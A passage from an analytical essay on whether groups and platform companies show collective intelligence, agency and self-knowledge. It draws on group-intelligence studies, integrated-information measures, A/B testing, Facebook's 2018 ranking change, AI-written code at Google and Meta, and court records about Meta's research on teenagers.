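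In the 2021 review, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on outside tasks, half the figure from the checkers game. The correlation for members' average intelligence was 0.06, but it came from only five samples. About 80% of the studies had too few groups to detect such correlations reliably.

This last problem also affects Rowe, Hattie and Munro's replication with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. The first covered vocabulary, and the second covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory. Neither factor predicted how well groups ranked supplies for surviving on the moon, and none of turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the proportion of women correlated significantly with group scores. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a correlation of 0.52. If the true figure is nearer 0.26, a study of 29 groups would miss it about three times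 in four. The two-factor model also fitted rather poorly, so the study is weak evidence for any particular structure.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 1,356 groups in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. They found that a more complicated, hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than the alternatives they tried, and that it did especially well for established groups.

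Small groups that do well on one laboratory task probably tend to do somewhat better on many others, but it's much less clear how far this extends. Rowe and colleagues describe a comparison of group tests in which a single factor appeared for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not for planning, creative work or decisions in which people's motives conflict. Managers presumably spend more of their time on the latter kinds of work.

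### Integrated information

Testing a group takes hours of its members' time. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, tried a method that needs only a record of who was active and when. They used integrated information, or phi, which Giulio Tononi and other neuroscientists had developed for a theory of consciousness. Phi measures the information a whole system carries beyond what its parts carry separately. Engel and Malone treated it as a possible measure of collaboration, whether or not it is related to consciousness.

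The definition uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss that nobody has seen has an entropy of one bit. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Phi is then:

phi = the sum over all parts of H(part now | part later) − H(whole now | whole later)

The calculation therefore infers earlier states from later ones. It first uses the later state of each part on its own to infer that part's earlier state, then uses the later state of the whole system to infer the whole system's earlier state. Phi is how much more uncertainty the second step removes than the first.

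In one example, two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and all four starting combinations are equally likely. At each step, each unit copies the other. A's later state is B's earlier state, so it reveals nothing about A's own earlier state and leaves one bit of uncertainty about it. The same is true of B. But someone who sees both later states can swap them to recover the starting combination, leaving no uncertainty. Phi is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits.

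If each unit instead keeps its own state, its later state reveals its earlier one, and the state of the whole system adds no further information. Phi is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The system holds as much information as before, but none of it depends on a connection between the units. Phi is also zero for a digital camera's sensor, which may have a million light detectors and an enormous number of possible states, because each detector responds only to its own part of the scene.

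With more than two units, the result depends on how one divides the system. Tononi uses the division into two parts that are as independent as possible, so a system made of two unconnected halves scores zero no matter how active each half is.

### Work groups, Wikipedia and internet traffic

Engel and Malone applied phi to three kinds of data.

| Study | What they recorded | What they found |
|---|---|---|
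| Four-person work groups | Who was speaking in each fifth of a second, or who typed each line of chat (61 groups analysed) | Correlation of 0.370 between phi and collective intelligence |
| Wikipedia editors | Who made each edit to 999 articles | Higher phi among editors of higher-quality articles |
| Internet traffic | Which computers sent data in each tenth of a second, for one minute about every six months from 2008 to 2014 | An upward trend in phi over time |

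The work groups came from the 2014 experiment that compared typing with talking, so Engel and Malone already had a collective intelligence score for each group. In the groups that talked, phi was highest when the researchers compared each moment with the one two seconds later, roughly the time it takes to hear a remark and answer it. The correlation between phi and collective intelligence was 0.370, which means phi accounted for about 14% of the variance in collective intelligence. Without one group that was a borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.290.

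Phi may partly be an indirect measure of how evenly group members take turns. A member who never speaks adds no uncertainty and so contributes nothing to phi. In the 2010 experiments, a simple measure of how unevenly people took turns was slightly more strongly related to collective intelligence than phi was here, although the groups were different. Engel and Malone accept that simpler measures might predict performance just as well, and propose comparing phi with how much each member participates relative to the others.

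For Wikipedia, the researchers calculated phi over the weeks before an article moved to a new quality grade. Phi was highest among editors of articles in the top two grades, lower for the middle two, and lowest for the bottom grade. The association between quality and phi remained after the researchers controlled for the number of editors and edits. This doesn't establish that the collaboration produced the quality, because editors who want a top grade for an already good article may work together more closely just before it's assessed, which would raise phi.

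The internet study is something like a measurement of Kelly's One Machine, on a very small scale. A monitor on a single high-capacity link in San Jose recorded between about 200,000 and 1.6 million computers in each minute of data, and Engel and Malone analysed samples of 100 at a time. Phi rose over the years in samples chosen by following messages from one computer to the next. As they had expected, it didn't rise in random samples, since two random computers seldom interact much. The trend also relies on a correction for new recording equipment, installed between September 2011 and March 2012, which caused a noticeable drop in phi.

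### Known faults of this version of phi

Engel and Malone defined phi with the entropy formula, but the versions they calculated use mutual information, which is how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another. They took the mutual information between the whole system's earlier and later states, and subtracted the mutual information between each part's earlier and later states. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, explain that the two formulas agree if all starting states are equally likely, as in the example of A and B. Otherwise they can give different answers, and both can go wrong.

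Suppose that A and B are unconnected, but both display the result of the same new coin toss at every step. Their later states reveal nothing about the earlier toss. Each unit alone therefore leaves one bit of uncertainty about its earlier state, for a total of two, but the pair leaves only one bit because the units always match. The entropy formula gives a phi of 1 bit, even though neither unit affects the other. Two employees who both stop work when the fire alarm goes off would look integrated in the same way.

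The mutual-information formula correctly gives zero in that case, but fails in another. If A and B start in the same state, either on or off, and stay there, the whole carries one bit from the earlier moment to the later one. A and B each carry that same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice and gives a phi of −1. A negative amount of integration makes little sense, though Mediano and colleagues suggest one can read it as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the parts hold the same information.

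In simulations of small networks, the mutual-information version of phi behaved so erratically that its usefulness for real data seemed doubtful. The entropy version mostly reflected outside noise that reached several units at once. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, had also noted the problem of negative values and classified hundreds of possible ways to define phi.

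Large groups are also harder to measure. A group of four people can be split in two in only seven ways, but a sample of 100 computers can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, too many to check. In the Wikipedia and internet studies, Engel and Malone therefore treated every editor or computer as a separate part. For articles with 14 editors or fewer, where they could also run the full search, the results of the two methods correlated at 0.83.

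Even with the shortcut, the program returned an impossible value or no value in 19.5% of the Wikipedia cases and 67% of the internet cases. In these cases, Engel and Malone repeatedly removed the 5% of editors or computers whose activity varied least until they got a valid value. They argue that these members would have had little effect on phi. The calculation also assumes that the statistical pattern of activity stays the same throughout the period, which they did not test. This assumption seems doubtful for an article whose editors are rushing to finish it.

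The result for work groups is the best supported, because the researchers could run the full search and had an independent measure of performance to compare with phi. The internet result is the weakest, because it has the most invalid values, tiny samples and no measure of performance.

### From groups to companies

None of these studies measured the intelligence of a company. The groups in the 2021 review had at most six members, who could all join the same conversation. A platform company has thousands of employees, most of whom never meet, and much of its work depends on software, budgets and rules that outlast any one team. Wikipedia's editors are closer to that scale, but no employer directs them. The computers on an internet link belong to rivals, customers and strangers who share no common purpose.

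The score *c* also compares groups that have attempted the same tasks. It doesn't measure a group's intelligence in absolute terms, so it has no meaning for a single company with nothing to compare it with.

Researchers in the laboratory also chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. A company mostly chooses its own tasks, and a test of its intelligence should partly measure how well it chooses. A company that declines to make phones because it would make bad ones has shown some sense, but it would get no marks for phones in a test with a fixed list of tasks.

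Phi is even less related to goals. The two units that copy each other have the highest phi possible for two such units, but they have no goals. Engel and Malone calculated phi from who was active, without using what anyone said or wrote. A group of lawyers and engineers could therefore have the same phi whether they spent a week fixing a faulty product or blaming each other for it, provided they took turns in the same pattern.

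Engel and Malone use the car industry to describe how phi might apply to firms, though they took no measurements. In the early twentieth century, hundreds of small companies made cars largely independently, so the industry would have had little integrated information. In one large company, engineering, manufacturing and sales all depend on one another, so phi would be higher. Their example also shows why more integration isn't always better, since a delay in engineering holds up the other departments.

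### What a test of a whole firm would need

To test whole firms, researchers would first have to decide what counts as part of each one, for example its staff, rules and software but not its users. They would then need varied problems that many firms faced at about the same time and none had chosen. These might include a new privacy law, a jump in the price of computing and a security flaw in widely used software.

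For each problem, researchers would score how far each firm achieved goals it had recorded beforehand, so that a firm could not change its stated goals afterwards to match the outcome. If the firms that coped well with the law also coped well with the security flaw, that would be some evidence of a general ability. The evidence would be stronger if the combined score predicted how well the same firms later handled a different kind of problem.

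A rich firm can hire lawyers, buy more computers and pay security experts, so wealth alone could make firms look generally intelligent, much as low effort could make laboratory groups look generally unintelligent. The researchers would therefore have to compare firms with similar resources and similarly able staff. They could also study the same firm before and after a reorganisation that kept most of its people, to see whether its organisation made a difference.

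No test of this kind seems to exist. Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether a short test could predict the long-term effectiveness of a top management team, and a review by Rowe and colleagues cites later work reporting a link between the collective intelligence factor and business performance. But a management team is a small group, and none of the 19 samples in the review was a firm.

There are also far too few companies like Google for such a study. Researchers would need about 114 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the review's estimate for small groups. They could include ordinary firms, but most of those don't run large ranking systems. They could also compare divisions within one large company, but a division has less control over its budget and goals than a firm does.

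## Observation of how platforms learn and pursue goals

Nobody seems to have measured the intelligence of a whole company, but outsiders can observe how platform companies learn. Much of it is trial and error on users, in a loop of five steps:

1. Software logs what users do, such as what they click on, how long they watch and whether they come back.
2. The ranking system uses these records to predict how each user will respond to each post or search result, and orders them accordingly.
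3. Staff propose a change and try it on a random sample of users, while another random sample keeps the existing version.
4. Analysts compare the two groups on a chosen metric, such as the share of users who return the next day.
5. If the new version does better, the company usually gives it to everyone, and their responses go into the logs.

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the change itself, not from one group having more people who like new features.

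In 2023, Google ran 16,871 search experiments on live users, usually starting with 0.1% of them, and 719,326 quality tests with outside raters, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. It launched 4,781 changes to search that year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that Microsoft runs about 100,000 tests on users a year and Meta runs hundreds of thousands. Companies may count their tests differently, so these figures show only the scale of testing.

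Most changes that platforms test are not real improvements. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of the share that succeed: about a third at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. Some of these figures are more than a decade old.

The low success rates are some of the better evidence that a company can learn something its staff don't know. Staff presumably propose changes they expect to work, and they are usually wrong. In Kelly's example of Google learning to spell, users who spelled well already knew the correct spellings. Here, nobody knows beforehand which version will do better, yet the company acts on the result. But trial and error requires little understanding. A company could find the best colour for a button this way without anyone knowing why people prefer it.

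### One test with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of a platform's users comment in a given week, and an engineer thinks that showing replies beneath each post would encourage more of them to comment. The company considers a rise to 10.1% worth having. On a service with two billion users, that would be two million more people commenting every week.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the company needs large groups. Kohavi and colleagues give a formula for the number of users in each:

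n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest change worth detecting, which is 0.001. For a yes-or-no metric, the variance is the share of people who say yes multiplied by the share who don't, so it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each group therefore needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.001² = 1,440,000 users.

After a week, 144,000 people in the control group (10.0%) have commented, compared with 145,440 (10.1%) in the group with visible replies. If the change had no effect, a gap of at least 0.07 percentage points would occur only about 5% of the time. The actual gap is 0.1 points, so the company launches the change.

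The company may still be wrong. If only 10% of its ideas are good, about 100 of every 1,000 tests like this one involve real improvements, and the tests detect 80 of them. Of the 900 useless changes, 2.5%, or 22 to 23, will also look like improvements by luck. So about 22% of the apparent successes are false. The test also didn't measure whether the new comments were friendly, or whether the people who wrote them will still use the service next year.

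### Whose goal is it?

In this example, the engineer wants the idea to succeed. A manager chose comments as the metric, perhaps because an annual plan calls for more of them. The ranking system predicts responses and sorts posts by a formula that other people wrote. It has a goal only in a limited sense. It reliably puts high-scoring posts first, but it can't decide that comments are the wrong thing to count.

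The goal arguably belongs to the company because the metric stays in use when employees leave. If the engineer leaves, the company will test the next engineer's ideas against the same metric, and over thousands of tests the service will drift towards whatever produces comments. This fits List and Pettit's definition of an agent fairly well, because what the company launches depends on both what the logs record and what the metric rewards.

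Google's engineers and data scientists still review every proposed change to search before its launch, and participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that test results are only one of several inputs to launch decisions. But the ranking system can do some learning while nobody is working on it, because software that trains on users' responses changes as new data arrives.

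### Short tests and long-term goals

The companies in the workshop cared most about outcomes over a quarter or a year, but most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, so companies use a short-term metric as a substitute for the long-term goal. This usually works. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Some of the exceptions concern the quality of what people see. Facebook removed several quality rules from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including rules against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and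 exceeded that of a comparison group.

A company that relied only on short tests would have made the wrong decision both times. Facebook and YouTube discovered this because people kept the tests running, which is some evidence that the platforms are intelligent. But Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large, representative set of long experiments to learn from.

Staff can also exploit a metric. One workshop participant described how a team might notice that people who are active a week after a test begins tend to be active two months later. The team might then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the short-term number but stop it from predicting the long-term one. If the company rewards the team anyway, the team has met its own goal at the expense of the company's.

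### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from showing people relevant content to getting friends and relatives to interact more. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main page, would prioritize posts that spark conversations. Zuckerberg justified the change with research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interaction, and predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

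Facebook also had a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had also been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

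To carry out the change, Facebook had to score how meaningful an interaction was. It based the scores partly on experiments, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Some users received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and staff used the results to predict how many extra posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. The resulting weights therefore reflected how well a response encouraged further posting, which isn't the same as how much it meant to anyone. Nieman Lab (2021) instead attributes the value of emoji reactions to Facebook's view that they signaled a stronger emotional response than a like.

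| Response to a post | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz, 15 according to CNN |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Such weights could favour arguments. Suppose the ranking system multiplies each weight by the chance that a user will respond in that way and adds the results. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. A post insulting a political party, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a long comment, scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25, so it ranks above the photo. This would happen even if everyone at Facebook disliked angry posts, because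 a long comment adds the same 30 points whether it is kind or insulting.

The change largely worked by the company's own metrics. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Content from close connections was also more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

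But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had attracted 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

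Some of this evidence comes from people with a motive to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that wants to run a nasty campaign might use Facebook as an excuse. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain much of the rise. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed. Still, the complaints matched Facebook's data scientists' findings that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

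Zuckerberg and the other managers wanted both healthier users and more interaction. The data scientists turned these goals into weights that captured interaction much better than health, and the ranking system applied them. Publishers and political parties largely drove the move towards anger, because they noticed what spread and made more of it. They don't belong to the company, so if some larger system learned to make politics angrier, that system included Facebook's users as well as its staff and software.

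### The warnings and what followed

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on the part of Facebook's ranking formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

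Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it caused a material loss of meaningful social interactions. That metric, which was meant to represent users' well-being, had become a reason to reject a change meant to protect them. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook later cut the value of emoji reactions from 5 points to between 0 and 2 by September 2020. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

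An observer inferring the company's goal from its behaviour would probably conclude that it was engagement, with well-being as a secondary aim. If well-being had come first, the company should have made a quick correction after the surveys in the summer of 2018. Instead, it accepted fixes on a few topics and resisted a broader one that might reduce interaction. A simpler explanation is that Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, rejected the broader fix. The documents support both explanations, and an observer could only tell them apart by finding cases in which Zuckerberg's preference differed from the choice that would raise the metrics.

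### Rival teams and unequal countries

The political scientists Fisher and Hassan (2025) take a more sceptical view in *Platforms are People Too*. They interviewed 18 current or former employees of Meta and Twitter (now X) and 15 current or former officials in Nigeria and Uganda, and concluded that social media firms "rarely think and act as single entities". Meta funded the research but did not control it. Around 20 other people connected with the firms refused to take part or didn't reply, so the sample may not be typical.

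One former WhatsApp employee described fights with Facebook over core values after Facebook bought the company in 2014. Facebook wanted a "From Facebook" screen to appear when WhatsApp opened. WhatsApp staff objected that this slowed the app down on poor connections in Africa and Asia, and Facebook's engineers replied that there was no delay in the United States. Both teams worked for the same company and presumably agreed about the delay, but they disagreed about which users' experience mattered.

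Companies also compete with themselves. Google launched a messaging app called Allo in 2016, when it already had Hangouts, and closed it less than three years later. Its testing system is divided too. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* found that shopping, travel, sports and other parts of Google's search each had a separate space for experiments, which lets teams run tests in parallel without interfering with one another. This setup requires some central coordination, but it also means that a travel team can improve its own numbers without finding out what its change does to shopping.

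Sometimes an executive replaces the organisation's answer with their own. In 2019, a Facebook team drafted rules on when to remove hate speech by politicians, after staff raised concerns that the company was judging Indian and American politicians by different standards. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, whom Fisher and Hassan cite, Zuckerberg called the draft insufficient and wrote another over a weekend. Staff can also put pressure on executives. Twitter's leaders disagreed about whether to ban Donald Trump in 2021 and gave in to staff who wanted the ban. Elon Musk bought the company the next year and restored the account. This abrupt reversal resulted from a change of owner, though in a person it would look like a conversion.

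Companies also behave differently in different countries. Internal documents from 2021 show that 87% of Facebook's spending against misinformation went to English-language content. Ugandan officials negotiated with Facebook that year after it banned hundreds of government accounts. They found its Nairobi staff willing to help but thought the staff had too little influence over colleagues in the United States. Uganda eventually banned the platform.

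This unequal treatment is weaker evidence against a company being a single agent than it first appears, because a company that cared only about money would also concentrate its efforts where it earned the most. The United States and Canada supplied 45% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Favouring them would be inconsistent with Meta's published standards but consistent with pursuing revenue. A former Twitter employee gave another explanation, saying that executives weren't "culturally aware" of African social media and asking why they would give priority to something they didn't know. Such ignorance is stronger evidence against a company's intelligence than against its agency.

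Internal conflict doesn't rule out agency either, since people also have conflicting desires, and List and Pettit require only reasonable consistency. A company's agency seems to depend on whether it has a regular way of settling its conflicts. A shared metric, such as daily users, provides one, and the separate efforts of different teams add up. No agreed metric exists for questions such as which politicians may break the rules, so the result depends much more on who has the authority or complains the most. A platform company may therefore be a fairly coherent agent when it tries to increase engagement and a poor one when it has to weigh harms.

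### AI systems inside the company

AI systems now do much of the work of building these services. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Meta was aiming for a similar share by the middle of the year. Pichai added that engineers were starting to supervise teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, instead of asking for one piece of code at a time. IT Brief UK reported that engineers still approve the code.

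The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much Google has changed, because AI could write three-quarters of the lines while people made all the important choices about what to build. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai considered the figure less relevant and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

Managers and staff also disagree about how much AI helps. In June, *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (环球网, 2026), a summary of 404 Media's reporting, described Google managers promoting AI coding tools while many engineers questioned their usefulness. *Mark Zuckerberg AI ajanlarının yavaş ilerlediğini söyledi* (Küstür, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in early July that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as expected. In August, *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With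 AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that his plan to replace employees with AI had failed when the company tried to carry it out. These reports are several months old and the technology develops quickly, but they suggest that the change has been less smooth than the code figures imply.

There seems to be no comparable figure for decisions. In one sense, software has made most of them for years, because no person chooses the order of results for each of the billions of searches that Google handles every day. But people decide which changes to launch, according to Google's account of its 2023 tests. The experts in the 2026 workshop still preferred simple metrics to complicated ones because decision-makers need to know why a number has moved, which suggests that those decision-makers are people.

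AI might make a company more unified. If every team used the same AI system, and it could read all their plans and test results, it might detect that the travel team was harming the shopping team, or that two groups were building the same product. It could also pass a data scientist's warning to everyone whose work it affected. But passing on information would not be enough. Zuckerberg already knew about the proposed fix in 2020, and the disagreement was about how much engagement to give up. An AI system would make the company more unified in this respect only if people let it settle such disagreements or it persuaded them to agree.

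If code takes less work to write, a company could just as easily become less unified. When a new product takes a large team months to build, managers have a strong reason to ask whether the company already has one like it. That reason weakens when products take less work to build. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Meta's engineers adopted a new way of working with AI to build Forum, a separate app for the conversations people already have in Facebook groups. Meta may have good reasons for a second app, but Forum is at least an example of AI helping a company build a product that overlaps with one it already has.

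For now, there is stronger evidence that AI is speeding up these companies than that it is unifying them. It mainly speeds up the middle of the learning loop, where staff build the changes they want to test. Each test still needs enough users, which teams already compete for, and long-term effects still take as long to appear. An AI system might write a new ranking rule in minutes, but Facebook would still have needed up to two years to discover that removing its quality rules made people use it less.

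## What internal and court records show about self-knowledge

A clever person can have little idea of how they affect others, and the same might be true of a company. A platform company that runs thousands of tests a year may not know what its products do to teenagers, or its researchers may know while its spokespeople say something else. Lawsuits against Meta have made many internal documents public, so outsiders can now check some of this.

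"Meta knew" can mean several things:

1. Someone in the company holds the information.
2. The people who make the relevant decisions receive it.
3. The company reports it accurately to outsiders.
4. The company changes its conduct because of it.
5. The company experiences something, such as unease.

Each of these can happen without the next. Suppose a researcher finds that midnight notifications keep teenagers awake. Executives may never read the finding, or one may read it and still approve a press release that denies it. The company may publish the finding and keep sending the notifications. Or, like a thermostat turning off the heating, it may stop sending them without feeling anything.

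The order can also vary. A company might fix a problem and never report it. It might also stop the notifications because a test showed that they drive users away, without anyone having considered their effect on sleep. Its conduct would then improve, but not because it knew about the harm.

Self-awareness, unlike self-monitoring, depends on how a company uses information about itself, so its false statements are hard to interpret as evidence. If nobody at the company knows the truth, a false statement shows a lack of self-awareness on that point, but if its leaders know the truth and hide it, they are using the company's knowledge of itself dishonestly. A jury that finds a company lied is therefore attributing some self-knowledge to it.

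### Chiang's argument about insight

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that companies can be very capable and still lack insight. He compared technology firms with imagined runaway AI systems, and found it odd that such a system could outthink everyone yet never step back and ask whether its current course is a good idea, as most adults have done. He concluded that we already live among corporations, which he considered machines with "a complete lack of insight".

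New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints a passage in which Chiang accepts that the people who run companies are presumably capable of insight into their own actions, but says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He adds that capitalism also erodes this ability, because it pushes people to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

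This reply changes the claim quite a lot. A company whose leaders have insight but gain nothing from it would need different incentives, rather than the better information or reasoning that a company without insight would need. In principle, one could tell the two apart by changing the rewards without giving the company new information. If its conduct improved, its leaders probably had the insight already.

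Lawsuits come fairly close to this test because they make harm expensive. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after the company had done most of the research on teenagers described below. The judge later found that Meta made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. This fits the idea of unrewarded insight, but the improvements may have other causes. Age-estimation technology may have improved in the same period, and some executives may have first learned of the old research through the lawsuit.

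"Complete lack of insight" therefore seems too strong for Meta. Before the 2018 ranking change, Zuckerberg had at least asked whether the company was pursuing the right goal, and many of its researchers asked later. Chiang's argument works better as a claim about who asks the question, since the people who study a product's harms often lack the authority to change it, which rests with people who have targets to meet.

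### Fifty-five subsystems

In March 2022, two veteran Facebook engineers tried to tell a court-appointed expert where the company kept personal data. The hearing was part of a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had acquired data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over its information about the people suing it, and the expert, Daniel Garrie, wanted to know what about 55 of the company's subsystems might contain.

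They couldn't say, and Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could, The Intercept reported. He thought even a team would need to make a significant effort. Garrie said someone must have a diagram. Zarashaw replied that Facebook's engineers seldom made them and that "the code is its own design document often". When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that software had inferred about users, Zarashaw did not know.

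Facebook had given the plaintiffs mostly what any user can get from its "Download Your Information" tool. Zarashaw explained that identifying what the tool left out would take more work than building it had. So the company's summary of what it held about a person might be incomplete, and the company had no easy way to find out how much was missing.

In Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*, a Meta spokesperson said that the systems were sophisticated and that "no single company engineer" could be expected to answer every such question, and pointed to the company's large privacy programme. The defence is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can say which of their neurons store a friend's birthday, and we don't conclude that they lack self-knowledge. But a person can usually say *what* they know about the friend, and Facebook could not readily say what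 it knew about the people suing it.

Facebook also had a reason to look ignorant in court, since it had resisted handing over more data for years. An internal document from 2021, leaked to Vice's technology site Motherboard, is better evidence because its writers were addressing colleagues. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and warned that Facebook didn't understand or control its systems well enough to promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. They may have exaggerated to win support for a repair project, but they had no obvious motive to help the plaintiffs.

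Meanwhile, Facebook's software kept using personal data to select advertisements. This is probably the clearest example in the records of intelligence without self-awareness, because the company could act on information that it could not locate or list. But the company was aware of the problem. The 2021 document is a form of self-knowledge, since it describes fairly precisely what the company did not know.

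### Research on teenagers

Meta monitored itself closely on other subjects. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal research and messages from 2018 to 2023.

| Date | What Meta's staff recorded |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and updates to counts were "addictive-like" |
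| June 2019 | Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent; teenagers are vulnerable because the brain area for judgement and foresight is still maturing |
| October 2020 | "People You May Know", a feature that suggests connections, was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules |
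| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use; 7.4% used it so late that it probably cost them sleep |
| June 2023 | The youngest users reported the most interference with their lives; engagement had an especially strong influence on ranking for teenagers |

The presentation from May 2020 drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. The company could estimate late-night use among teenagers to a tenth of a percentage point, even though it couldn't say what it stored about a particular person. A likely reason is that Meta built good tools for measuring what helped it sell advertising, and a diagram of where its data went would not have helped with that. It already had teams and logs for measuring how long people stayed and what brought them back.

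These documents show that someone at Meta had the information, but they are weaker evidence about who else received it. A presentation may have reached only five people, and the October 2020 figure comes from one employee's chat message. The state's lawyers also presumably chose the most damaging examples they could find. Some of the court's evidence about what Meta "knew" came from outside experts who testified about the company's documents.

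Meta has often objected to how others read its research. According to an internal slide that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that body image was the exception. For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. The survey couldn't show whether Instagram helped or harmed the girls, because teenagers may not know what is making them feel worse.

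Meta regularly publishes figures on how often people break its rules. The New Mexico court found that these figures did not adequately inform users of the risks. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the figures reflect what Meta can detect, not how common the problems are.

Suppose that users send 1,000 threats, and the company's software recognises 100 and removes 95. The company can truthfully report that it removed 95% of the threats it found, although 905 remain. Reports about rule-breaking also leave out harms that break no rule, such as a teenager staying up until 3 a.m. watching harmless videos. An accurate report can therefore leave outsiders knowing much less than the company's own researchers do.

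### Project Mercury

Court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025 describe a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured the effect of deactivating Facebook. According to the filings, people who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

The school districts suing Meta and other platforms alleged that Meta then ended the study without publishing the findings. Meta's internal explanation was that negative media coverage of Facebook had influenced the participants' answers. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that silence would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, which had known that cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had stopped the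 study because its method was flawed, and that for more than a decade Meta had listened to parents and made real changes to protect teenagers.

Meta's objection to the method is serious. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. No version of the experiment can fully avoid this, because there is no placebo for Facebook. But the result was not surprising, since *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and three other economists, had found a small improvement in well-being among people paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those participants also knew what they had given up, so the agreement between the studies isn't conclusive. A company that wanted to know the answer could have improved the study, for example by running it for longer or adding measures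 that rely less on self-reports.

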